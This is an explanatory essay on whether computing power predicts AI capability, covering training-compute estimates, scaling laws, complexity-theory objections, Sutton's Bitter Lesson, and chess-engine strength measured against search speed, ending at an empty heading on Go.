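# Computing Power as Evidence of AI Capability: Uses and Misuses

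## What the argument from computing power claims

Computing power is the capacity of machines to carry out arithmetic. For half a century, people have used measures of it, such as counts of operations or chips, to infer what artificial intelligence can do or when it will be able to do it. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, blamed the field's disappointing progress on computers a million times too weak. In 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. Both men link ability to computing power, but their claims differ, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the other.

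### Counting the operations

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are very large formulas whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A token is a word or a fragment of one. The web pages used as training data in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for answers or actions that score well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

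The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. "Compute" can mean a number of operations or a rate, operations per second. Lennart Heim, in *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), compares the number to a distance, which a faster vehicle covers sooner but does not shorten. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. By custom it covers only the final training run and not the trial runs before it, so it understates the computation used to develop the model. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to produce its answers.

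A short formula gives the training compute of most language models:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. To work out how the parameters should change, the computer then goes back through the network at about twice that cost, which adds 4. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about

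6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

An older Nvidia chip, the V100, has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. Large training runs typically reach 30–50% of the peak, according to *Estimation*, a guide to how the research group Epoch AI fills its database of models. At 30%, one V100 would need about 500 years for Chinchilla's training, and ten thousand of them would need 18 days. Answering takes far less computing. Chinchilla uses about 2 operations per parameter for each token it writes, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of a thousand tokens, so its training took as much computing as about four billion such answers. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used up to 10²⁶ FLOP in training, including reinforcement learning, or about 170 times Chinchilla's total, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong.

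The formula's estimate is only as accurate as the parameter and token counts used. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10²³ reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). For LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, the same paper lists 674 billion training tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues list 168 billion. The formula gives 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP with the first count and about a quarter of that with the second.

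The formula also deliberately omits the computation that relates each token to the text before it, which Kaplan and colleagues dropped because it is small when the passage is short. By their fuller formula, for a network 8,000 numbers wide, the omitted computation is about 2% of the counted computation when the network reads 2,000 tokens at a time, but twice the counted computation at 200,000 tokens. In a "mixture of experts", a network that uses only some of its parameters on any one token, N should include only the active parameters.

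Companies often keep both N and D secret. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the number and type of chips and the length of the training run. It labels its estimate for GPT-4 "speculative", a grade that allows for an error of about a factor of 31 in either direction. When the chips are also unknown, it infers training compute from the model's test scores. It warns against using these score-based estimates to study how scores depend on compute, because the estimates already assume a relation between the two.

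The results in this argument can be measured by loss or perplexity. Loss is the average error of a model's predictions of the next token. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every candidate. If it gave the token that came next a probability of one half, its loss at that point is −ln(0.5) = 0.69; if it gave one tenth, the loss is 2.30. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of 7.4, about the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants AI developers to adopt perplexity as a shared measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the idea but objects that the measure leaves out everything after pretraining and that scores depend on how a developer splits text into tokens.

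A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it comes closer to what most people mean by ability. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score.

### Necessity, regularity and sufficiency

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, doubted Moravec's essay when it was new, for two reasons. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought that the computers of 1976 could already reach it if programmed well enough.

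With the second remark, McCarthy was denying necessity, the claim that an ability cannot appear below some amount of computation. This claim covers every program anyone might write, so one success below the supposed minimum refutes it, but no number of failures can prove it. People usually mean something weaker, a minimum for the methods they know. The least computation that has so far produced an ability depends on the methods in use at the time, and it changes as they do. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that on two benchmarks, newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 beat older ones with the same training compute.

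In the first remark he was denying sufficiency, the claim that the ability arrives when the computation does, with no further discovery needed. A modern version is the strong scaling hypothesis, which Heim takes from the essayist Gwern Branwen. It holds that once researchers have a design that scales, they need only train ever larger networks to get ever more sophisticated behaviour. Heim adds that it is still open whether anyone has the right design. This is a large reservation, because if nobody has it, a discovery is still needed, and the amount of hardware doesn't determine when that will happen.

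McCarthy did concede that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase in computing power that Moravec was asking for. More computing power may be the easiest way to make progress without being necessary or sufficient, and much of what people observe about it supports only this weaker claim.

The regularity claim is that, with methods held fixed, more computation gives predictably better results. It has by far the best evidence of the three, since researchers can test it by training many models of different sizes and fitting a formula to their losses, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with more than 400. But holding methods fixed is a demanding condition, because a compute budget predicts a result only if one also knows how the developer divided it between model size and training data. Chinchilla had the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, but did better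 on a large range of tests with a quarter of the parameters and about four times as much data. The usual rule of thumb, repeated in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is about 20 tokens per parameter, which is optimal only for reaching the lowest loss with a fixed training budget.

A predictable loss also does not establish which abilities a model will have. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, responded to OpenAI's published curve by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on it. These remarks are compatible, because loss can follow a smooth curve even if people learn only afterwards what the points on it mean in practice.

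The difference between the claims matters most when somebody names a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the estimated threshold for an ability is 10²⁸ FLOP, that the largest training run today uses 10²⁶, and that the largest run grows fourfold a year. Reaching 10²⁸ then takes 3.3 years. If that much computing power is necessary but not sufficient, the ability will arrive no sooner than 3.3 years from now, and may never arrive. If it is sufficient, 3.3 years is the latest date, provided that somebody pays for the run. Regularity alone gives an expected loss for a run of that size, but no date for the ability. A forecaster who publishes a year based only on evidence of regularity has therefore also assumed sufficiency.

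### What "proportional" and "logarithmic" mean

Claims about computing power also differ in the assumed relation between computing power and results. Under a proportional relation, ten times the computing power gives ten times the result. Under a power law, each tenfold increase multiplies the result by some other fixed factor. Under a logarithmic relation, each tenfold increase adds a fixed amount to the result.

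| Resources | Proportional | Power law (square root) | Logarithmic (one point per tenfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 4 |

Real data do not always separate these curves. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law of computation with a very small exponent, 0.05. If the loss starts at 1, three successive tenfold increases in computation bring it to 0.89, 0.79 and 0.71. The steps shrink so slowly that over this range the curve could easily pass for a logarithmic one. The difference matters over much larger ranges. Under the power law, halving the loss takes about a million times the computation, and the loss never reaches zero, whereas a logarithmic curve would eventually fall below zero.

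A deeper problem with claims such as "intelligence is proportional to resources" is that they depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. If three models use 1, 10 and 100 units of resources and score 1, 2 and 3 on a test, their ability is logarithmic in resources. If the results are then reported on a new scale, where each old point counts as a factor of ten, the scores become 1, 10 and 100, and ability is proportional to resources. The models and their order are the same, and only the spacing between scores has changed. Seismologists can likewise describe an earthquake by its magnitude or its energy, but this causes no problem because they can measure the energy and convert. Intelligence has no agreed underlying quantity, so "proportional" and "logarithmic" have no definite meaning here until someone names a scale and gives a reason to take its units seriously.

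In *Three Observations*, Altman describes intelligence as growing with the logarithm of resources, so equal additions of resources bring smaller and smaller gains in intelligence. He also writes that the social and economic value of each further step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. If every step took ten times the resources and multiplied the value by exactly ten, value would be proportional to resources. On his stronger assumption, value grows faster than resources. He supports the logarithm with the scaling laws, which he calls accurate over many orders of magnitude. But the laws fitted by Kaplan and colleagues and by Hoffmann and colleagues relate resources to loss, and getting from loss to intelligence requires a further inference.

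The available scales can show different amounts of progress between the same two models. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly equal pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. He attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

None of this refutes the prediction that machines will far exceed human ability. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers no and grants that more hardware will not always produce a smarter AI. It argues that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, yet humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees. One can rank two minds that are far apart without a unit to measure the gap, but plotting intelligence on a curve requires such a unit.

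### Effective compute

Better methods let a developer reach the same result with fewer operations, so counting operations alone is a poor way to compare models from different years. Researchers therefore use effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods. If a laboratory runs 4 times as much hardware as before for the same length of time, using methods that are 3 times as efficient, it has 4 × 3 = 12 times the effective compute. With its old methods, it would have needed 12 times as many operations as before to get the same result. The factor of 4 may itself come from spending twice as much on chips that do twice as much per dollar.

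The multiplication assumes that a method helps equally at every scale, but many methods don't. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers in which the mixture of experts gives a 1.1-fold gain in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and a 4-fold gain in a run of 10²⁵. A developer who measured the gain in the small run and applied it to the large one would calculate 1.1 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP instead of the correct 4 × 10²⁵.

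Using effective compute can also make a claim untestable. Suppose someone holds that an ability requires 10²⁸ effective FLOP, and a model then shows it after a training run of only 10²⁶ FLOP. They can reply that the new methods must have been a hundred times as efficient. If the ability itself is the only evidence of that efficiency, no observation could count against the requirement. Anyone who states a threshold in effective FLOP has to measure the efficiency some other way, for example by comparing how much computation old and new methods need to reach the same loss.

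## Theoretical reasons why more computation should or should not bring more ability

McCarthy doubted that the ideas of 1976 would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. But with unlimited processing power, some ideas of the time would have solved a very wide range of problems. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin had published a procedure that requires no insight into the problem it is solving. Given enough time, it solves any problem that some program can solve and whose answers a computer can check.

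### What unlimited computation would solve

Levin's universal search tries every possible program, whereas exhaustive search tries every possible answer. It runs all programs side by side, checks whatever each one produces and stops at the first correct answer, as Marcus Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. A program of *l* bits gets a share 2⁻ˡ of the total time, so short programs get more than long ones. If such a program would solve the problem in T steps, including the check, universal search needs at most 2ˡ × T steps. The factor 2ˡ does not grow with the size of the problem, so as problems get larger, universal search slows down no faster than the best program anyone could write.

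But the factor is enormous. For a program of 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of text, it is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Chinchilla's training took 5.9 × 10²³ operations, or about 2⁷⁹. Even if every program finished in a single step, universal search with that budget could be relied on to find only programs of up to 79 bits, about ten characters. With 10²⁶ operations, the upper end for most of the Claude models of 2026, that length would rise to 86 bits. So 170 times the computing power adds less than one character to that length, which is too little to support a useful forecast.

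Hutter devised an algorithm that avoids the large multiplier. It searches for proofs that one program does the same job as another, only faster, and in the long run it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof. However, it also needs a one-off set of extra steps, whose number doubles with every extra bit of proof length. By his formula, a proof of 1,000 bits requires more than 10³⁰² of these steps.

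Both algorithms need an exact statement of the problem, and many problems lack one. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, observes that with unlimited computation, perfect chess would be trivial, but driving a car or surviving in nature would not, because it is hard to say exactly what those tasks are. He proposes a general definition, an ideal agent called AIXI, which receives an observation and a reward after each action. Before each action, AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation never finishes. Hutter's time-limited version considers only strategies of up to *l* bits that take up to *t* steps per action. It needs about t × 2ˡ steps for each action, and he expects it to work in toy environments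 at best.

Even with unlimited computation, AIXI would still have to learn a good deal from experience. Hutter describes a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stops for good. It has no time to learn that it should have recharged, so somebody has to build that knowledge in. Which programs count as "shorter" also depends on the language they are written in. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI misbehave drastically.

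These results support the claim that computation is sufficient for ability, but only when it is unlimited and combined with a clear goal, enough experience and a sensible starting language. They establish that no separate discovery is needed in principle, but not that any attainable amount of computation would be enough.

### The complexity objection

Critics of ambitious forecasts use the same exponential growth to argue that extra computing power adds very little ability. Their standard example is 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the task is to answer a set of yes-or-no questions so that every rule on a list is satisfied. Each rule gives an answer to each of three questions, and at least one of those three answers must appear in the solution. With *n* questions there are 2ⁿ combinations of answers. Ten more questions multiply that number by 1,024, so a computer a thousand times as fast can search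 all the combinations for about ten more questions in the same time.

How much a faster machine helps depends on how quickly the required computation grows with the size of the problem. The table gives the largest problem a computer can solve in an hour.

| Steps needed for size *n* | At a million steps per second | At a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| n | 3.6 billion | 3.6 trillion |
| n² | 60,000 | 1.9 million |
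| n³ | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 31 | 41 |

Brute-force search has logarithmic returns, since each tenfold increase in computing power lets it handle 3.3 more choices. Running the same machine ten times longer adds the same number. A table from Garey and Johnson's *Computers and Intractability* (1979), reproduced on the web page *Orders of Magnitude*, gives times for a machine that takes a million steps per second. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps for n items takes one second for 20 items, 35.7 years for 50 and 366 centuries for 60.

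All this concerns brute force, and a cleverer method might avoid it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. A single counterexample was enough to refute it, and that happened in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm, discovered by a Claude model, whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. An OpenAI model also refuted the hypothesis. Neither refutation makes hard puzzles easy. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. As with universal search, a theorem about growth in the limit is no guide to performance at the sizes people work with.

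A weaker conjecture, P ≠ NP, is still open. It implies only that the time needed for 3-SAT must eventually outgrow every fixed power of *n*, which can be true even if that time grows more slowly than any exponential. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, is 96% confident that P ≠ NP. He also reports that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which sets a minimum on the additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent, a particular function of a square table of numbers. So mathematicians have proved that some tasks need a minimum amount of computation, but this result covers only the exact calculation of one function. Nobody has proved such a minimum for writing a good essay or running a company.

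Ramez Naam, a technology writer, applied the complexity objection to AI itself. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could design one only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as they are, which is about 70% of its own level. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued that some mathematical problems will always be challenging for computers, and that people who can make progress on them need never worry about running out of work.

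Gwern Branwen replies to both in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam's AI could copy itself and get a successor 100% as intelligent with almost no effort. Naam also assumes a fixed supply of computing power, but a capable agent could acquire more. Myhrvold had cited chess and Go as AI's most impressive successes, and Branwen points out that these games are hard in the same sense that was supposed to put mathematics beyond AI's reach. AI has since succeeded in mathematics too, including by refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis and proving VP ≠ VNP.

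Branwen first makes the general reply that complexity theory usually measures how much computation an exact answer takes in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In 1954, the largest problem solved exactly had 49 cities. Researchers have since solved one with 85,900 cities, for which the number of possible trips has more than 386,000 digits. Faster computers alone could not have extended brute-force search from 49 cities to 85,900, so nearly all of the progress must have come from better methods. Even larger problems can be handled if a slightly longer trip is acceptable. By 2007, researchers had found a trip through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length.

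Branwen next points out that complexity theory deliberately ignores constant factors. The number of steps can grow at the same rate for two agents even if one runs thousands of times as fast as the other, and Branwen thinks this could let the faster agent handle problems several times as large. That is right for a task that needs n³ steps, where a thousandfold advantage allows problems ten times the size, but in a brute-force search through 2ⁿ combinations the same advantage adds only ten choices. Faster hardware therefore resolves the objection only where somebody has already found a method whose steps grow more slowly, often through approximation.

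Finally, a small advantage at a task can have large consequences. If a shipping company's profit is a few per cent of its revenue, removing the last 1–2% of waste from its routes matters a great deal. Advantages also add up over repeated contests. Branwen calculates that a chess program that beats the world champion in 94% of single games would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats and have had a much larger effect on the world, whatever the returns to each extra neuron. But elephants have three times as many neurons as humans, so neuron count alone does not rank animals by ability.

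The objection remains valid for exact search through unstructured possibilities, where more computation brings tiny returns. Anyone whose forecast relies on that method should expect little from faster chips. But the objection does not limit what an agent can achieve with good approximations. Aaronson, in a passage that Branwen quotes, notes that robots would not need to solve every hard problem to defeat humanity, only to have better rules of thumb than people do.

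### The Bitter Lesson

Drawing on seventy years of AI research, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that can use more computation eventually outperform others by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers plan their projects as if that cost were constant, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. This helps at first, but the program later stops improving, and programs that rely on search or learning overtake it as computing gets cheaper.

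His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, some teams gave their programs knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to teams that used statistical models, which needed much more computation. In vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but neural networks later replaced those programs.

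Sutton's claim is about how methods rank over time. It is compatible with McCarthy's doubts, because in Sutton's examples computing power succeeds only after "a means was found to put it to good use". Sutton also does not say when a method will succeed. He draws the same lesson from chess and Go, but by his account search and learning succeeded in Go about twenty years after search did in chess. He picks fields in which general methods won and does not count general methods that used a lot of computation and failed. His history is good evidence for McCarthy's concession that more computing power may be the easiest way forward, but much weaker evidence that it is enough on its own.

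The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had only moved to other parts of the work. The best-known networks for labelling images are convolutional, meaning their designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks thought a network without this feature would need many orders of magnitude more computation to learn it. He also counted choosing the network's structure, planning its training and labelling its examples as ways of building in knowledge. He saw results suffer where people had left knowledge out. For example, one network classified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake no human makes, because people know that stop signs are red.

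Sutton and Brooks hardly disagree about the facts. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, but he treats these as a small remainder after researchers have discarded nearly everything else, while Brooks treats them as the reason the method works. Brooks's view has more practical consequences for forecasters, because if each advance needs a new human idea about structure or training, a curve of computing power contains only part of the information needed to predict the next one.

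Brooks was less successful on costs. He argued that Moore's law was slowing, that only very large companies could afford the largest training runs, and that this was not a sustainable way to make further progress. But the runs kept growing, by a factor of roughly 300 from GPT-3 in 2020 to the upper end of the range for most Claude models of 2026. Developers achieved part of this growth by spending more, and Sutton's explanation doesn't cover that part because it depends on falling prices.

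### Why error should follow a power law

Sutton's argument does not cover how much a learning method gains from each increase in scale. Experiments show that the loss falls as a power law, and theorists have offered two main explanations.

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed in 2020 that the exponent depends on the dimension of the data, which is the number of independent ways in which the examples vary. Temperature sensors give a simple picture. Along a road, ten times as many sensors make the gaps between them ten times smaller. Spread over a field, they make the gaps only about three times smaller, because they have to cover two directions. In *d* dimensions, the gap shrinks as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of sensors or, in a network, the number of parameters. If the network in effect draws straight lines between known points, its error shrinks with the square of the gap. The loss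 in turn grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss that training can remove falls as

N^(−4/d).

Ten times the parameters cut this part of the loss by 90% with 4 dimensions, but by only about 20% with 40. The theory thus explains why exponents are small for rich data such as language, and researchers can test it by measuring the dimension separately. Inferring the dimension from the exponent is much less informative. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for model size, 0.076, implies about 53 dimensions, while the 0.34 fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues implies about 12. Much of the gap arises because only Hoffmann and colleagues subtract a minimum loss that no model could remove.

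Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested a different mechanism in 2023. They suppose that prediction consists of many separate skills, each of which a network either has or lacks. If the skills are ranked from most to least often needed, the *k*th is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α). A network learns the most frequent skills first. If it has room for *n* of them, the remaining loss comes from the rarer ones, whose frequencies add up to an amount proportional to 1/n^α. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the loss falls as a power law of model size with exponent α, which is larger when skills become rare more quickly.

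This theory also links the exponent for model size, α, to the exponent for data, which researchers can measure independently. When data are the bottleneck, a network must encounter a skill some minimum number of times to learn it, and the exponent for data is α/(1 + α), which is always smaller than α. From Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.34 for model size, the theory predicts 0.25 for data, and they measured 0.28. From Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076, it predicts 0.071, but they measured 0.095, which is larger than their exponent for model size and so contradicts the theory. The evidence is therefore mixed.

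Either mechanism would support the regularity claim by giving a reason to expect the curve to continue beyond the models researchers have already trained. Neither implies that a low enough loss amounts to human-level ability, or that there is a minimum amount of computation that better methods could not reduce.

The skills theory also explains why a smooth loss curve can't be used to predict when a model will acquire a given skill. The total loss falls smoothly, but the network acquires each skill in one step, when it becomes large enough to reach that skill's place on the list. A forecaster would have to know that place, and nobody has the list. If a forecaster puts a skill at place one million when it is really at place ten million, the network needs ten times the expected parameters and, if the training data grow in proportion, a hundred times the training compute. At fourfold growth in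 compute a year, as in the earlier example, the forecast is 3.3 years too early, even if the forecaster has the exact formula for the curve.

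## Chess and Go: playing strength measured against computing power

Researchers can compare two chess programs by having them play each other, so they don't need a list of the skills that make up chess, which is something nobody has for language. They can also vary only the computation, by giving one copy of a program twice as long as another to choose its moves.

### The Elo scale

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. The difference *d* between two ratings predicts the stronger player's average score per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½:

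expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 100-point lead predicts a score of 64%, a 200-point lead 76%, and a 400-point lead 91%. The predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change them.

Elo ratings give chess an agreed scale, which intelligence lacks. A player's rating is a logarithm of its "playing strength", and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. If ratings rise linearly with the logarithm of computation, playing strength therefore follows a power law in computation, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains. Elo also assumes that if player A beats B and B beats C, A would beat C. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, notes that ratings for rock-paper-scissors would be meaningless because the game breaks this assumption.

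Draws also distort the scale. *Useful data*, a collection of test results for the leading chess program Stockfish, compares versions 17 and 14 with equal thinking time. Version 17 leads by 164 points when games start from lopsided positions, but by only 72 when they start from more balanced ones, where most games end in draws.

### What a doubling of speed is worth

A traditional chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then scores the resulting positions with a formula that counts pieces and other advantages. One move by one player is called a ply. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, tested how search depth affects playing strength using Belle, a chess machine he had built with Joe Condon. Belle played twenty-game matches against itself, with one side searching one ply deeper. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against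 the four-ply version, which scored 5½ against the five-ply version. By the Elo formula, the extra ply was worth about 240 points in the first match and 170 in the second. Twenty games are a small sample, so either figure could easily be wrong by 100 points.

He then played versions searching four to nine plies against one another. His rule of thumb was that each extra ply added 250 rating points and each doubling of speed added 100. These figures agree if each extra ply takes about 5.5 times the computation. He found that the gains shrank above a rating of about 2000. In the early 1980s he estimated that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies would be world class.

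In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke, who writes on LessWrong, made a similar measurement with Stockfish 8, from 2016. Hippke repeatedly halved the program's thinking time and played each version against the one with half its time. The results of individual halvings were noisy, so the table groups them in threes.

| Positions searched per move | Elo | Average gain per doubling since the row above |
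|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 1903 | |
| 34,100 | 2716 | 271 |
| 273,100 | 3030 | 105 |
| 2.2 million | 3240 | 70 |
| 17.5 million | 3302 | 21 |

The average over the whole range is 117 points per doubling, near Ken Thompson's figure, but it would be a poor prediction of the gain at either end. The gain also depends on the program. When the number of positions per move doubled from about 2 million to 4 million, Stockfish 8 gained only 28 points, while Houdini 3 gained 79.

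Some of the flattening may come from the scale, since strong programs draw more often. At the 2022 world championships, every game among the three best programs ended in a draw, according to the organisers' report, *The 2022 World Computer Chess Championships*.

### Deep Blue

The same report credits Ken Thompson's 1982 paper on speed and strength with accelerating a race for faster hardware, which culminated in IBM's Deep Blue. In May 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. It had 480 custom chess chips, each able to search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, as their designer reports in *IBM's Deep Blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999). Together the chips could have searched about a billion positions a second, but IBM's *Deep Blue* gives 200 million for the whole machine. It also gives a speed of 11.38 billion FLOP per second, about one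 eleven-thousandth of a V100's peak. That figure leaves out the chess chips, which did most of the computing but no floating-point arithmetic, so a FLOP count is a poor measure of Deep Blue's computing power.

The result fits the earlier measurements quite well. Belle searched 160,000 positions a second by 1980, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. Deep Blue was 1,250 times as fast, enough to search about four plies deeper. Since Belle searched eight plies, that puts Deep Blue at about 12, the depth Ken Thompson had named. His rule of 100 points per doubling in speed fits less well. It would raise Belle's rating of roughly 2300 to above 3300, while Hippke puts Deep Blue at about 2900. The Deep Blue team had planned its hardware with a more cautious rule of 200 points per tenfold increase in speed, which gives 2920.

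After Kasparov beat an earlier version in 1996, the team doubled Deep Blue's speed but also made the chips recognise more patterns, as team member Murray Campbell recalls in IEEE Spectrum's *How IBM's Deep Blue Beat World Champion Chess Player Garry Kasparov*. Six games are also too few to establish that Deep Blue was the stronger player. On the Swedish rating list for chess computers, the best machine did not pass the highest human rating until 2006, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. By then most developers had given up special hardware, and the leading programs ran on ordinary laptops.

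### New programs on old machines, and old programs on new ones

If laptops could overtake a supercomputer within a decade, better software must account for much of the gain. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimated how well Stockfish 8 would play on old computers by limiting the number of positions it could search. By this estimate, it would have reached Kasparov's level on a 486 desktop PC from 1994. The 2021 measurements, which matched old machines to the program's speed more directly, moved the date to 1997. Ordinary PC programs of the day did not reach that level until about 2006, so the better software was equivalent to roughly ten years of hardware progress.

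Beating Kasparov therefore required Deep Blue's computing power only with the methods of 1997. Both dates are approximate because Hippke did not reproduce the limited memory of old machines or adapt the program to it.

The reverse experiment, running an old program on new hardware, is harder. Hippke ran Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against a modern Stockfish on the same computer, and Rebel lost all 1,000 games. New hardware did not make up for old software, but a program that never scores has no measurable rating. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) therefore compares two closer rivals, Stockfish 3 (2013) and Stockfish 13 (2021). The older version needed 32 times as much computation to match the newer one. Over the same eight years, good home computers became about eight times as fast. That speed-up raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points, which is 50% of the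 gap between the versions on a rating list that includes many programs. In the Stockfish team's own tests, where versions play each other, the gap is larger and the speed-up covers only 30% of it. Hippke concludes that hardware accounts for 30–50% of the progress and software for 50–70%.

Counting doublings of computing power avoids having to choose a rating list. Hardware contributed three doublings and software the equivalent of five, so the hardware share is 3/8, or about 38%. But Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less, and the value of software changes with the time available. *Useful data* reports that when Stockfish 17 has ten seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move, Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as long to play equally well. When Stockfish 17 has a minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move, Stockfish 14 needs about 16 times as long. This is a measured example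 of the scale-dependent improvement that Davidson illustrated with invented numbers.

In a later comment, Hippke called a fixed percentage ["not a good answer"](#) because each doubling of hardware adds less to an old program's strength than the one before, so the software share grows with the number of years compared.

Software gains have also continued: the Stockfish developers measured an improvement of up to 44 points for version 19 over version 18.

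### Steady gains at exponential cost

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) credits hardware with much more of the progress in computer chess. It compares the ratings of programs from 1957 to 2019 with the number of positions each could search per second. A tenfold increase in speed was associated with 242 more Elo points, or 73 per doubling. Differences in speed accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings, and the paper attributes the remaining 12% to other causes, such as better algorithms.

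Hardware and software improved over the same years. If both rise steadily, a comparison across programs will count the gains from better software as gains from speed. Hippke's experiments separate the two by running different programs with equal computation, so they are better evidence of how much each contributed. Neil Thompson and his co-authors partly allow for this by saying in their conclusion that the contribution of computing power implicitly includes the algorithms needed to harness it.

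A single program's rating rises more slowly as its computation grows, while the historical record is close to a straight line because programmers kept replacing old programs with ones that made better use of fast machines. Anyone who extends the historical line is therefore assuming that software will keep improving too.

The study found the same pattern of steady gains for exponentially growing computation in three practical fields:

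| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts three days ahead | Temperature error falls by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein structure prediction | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration at BP | Drilling success rises by 43 percentage points | 85% |

At that rate, making a weather forecast one degree more accurate takes about a thousand times the computing power. The weather result is the most reliable, since forecasters can run the same model for longer and check whether it improves. The protein result is based on five models, the only ones in about 200 papers whose computation could be worked out. For oil, the researchers planned to study four companies but dropped three because the data were scarce or doubtful.

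### Why Go was different

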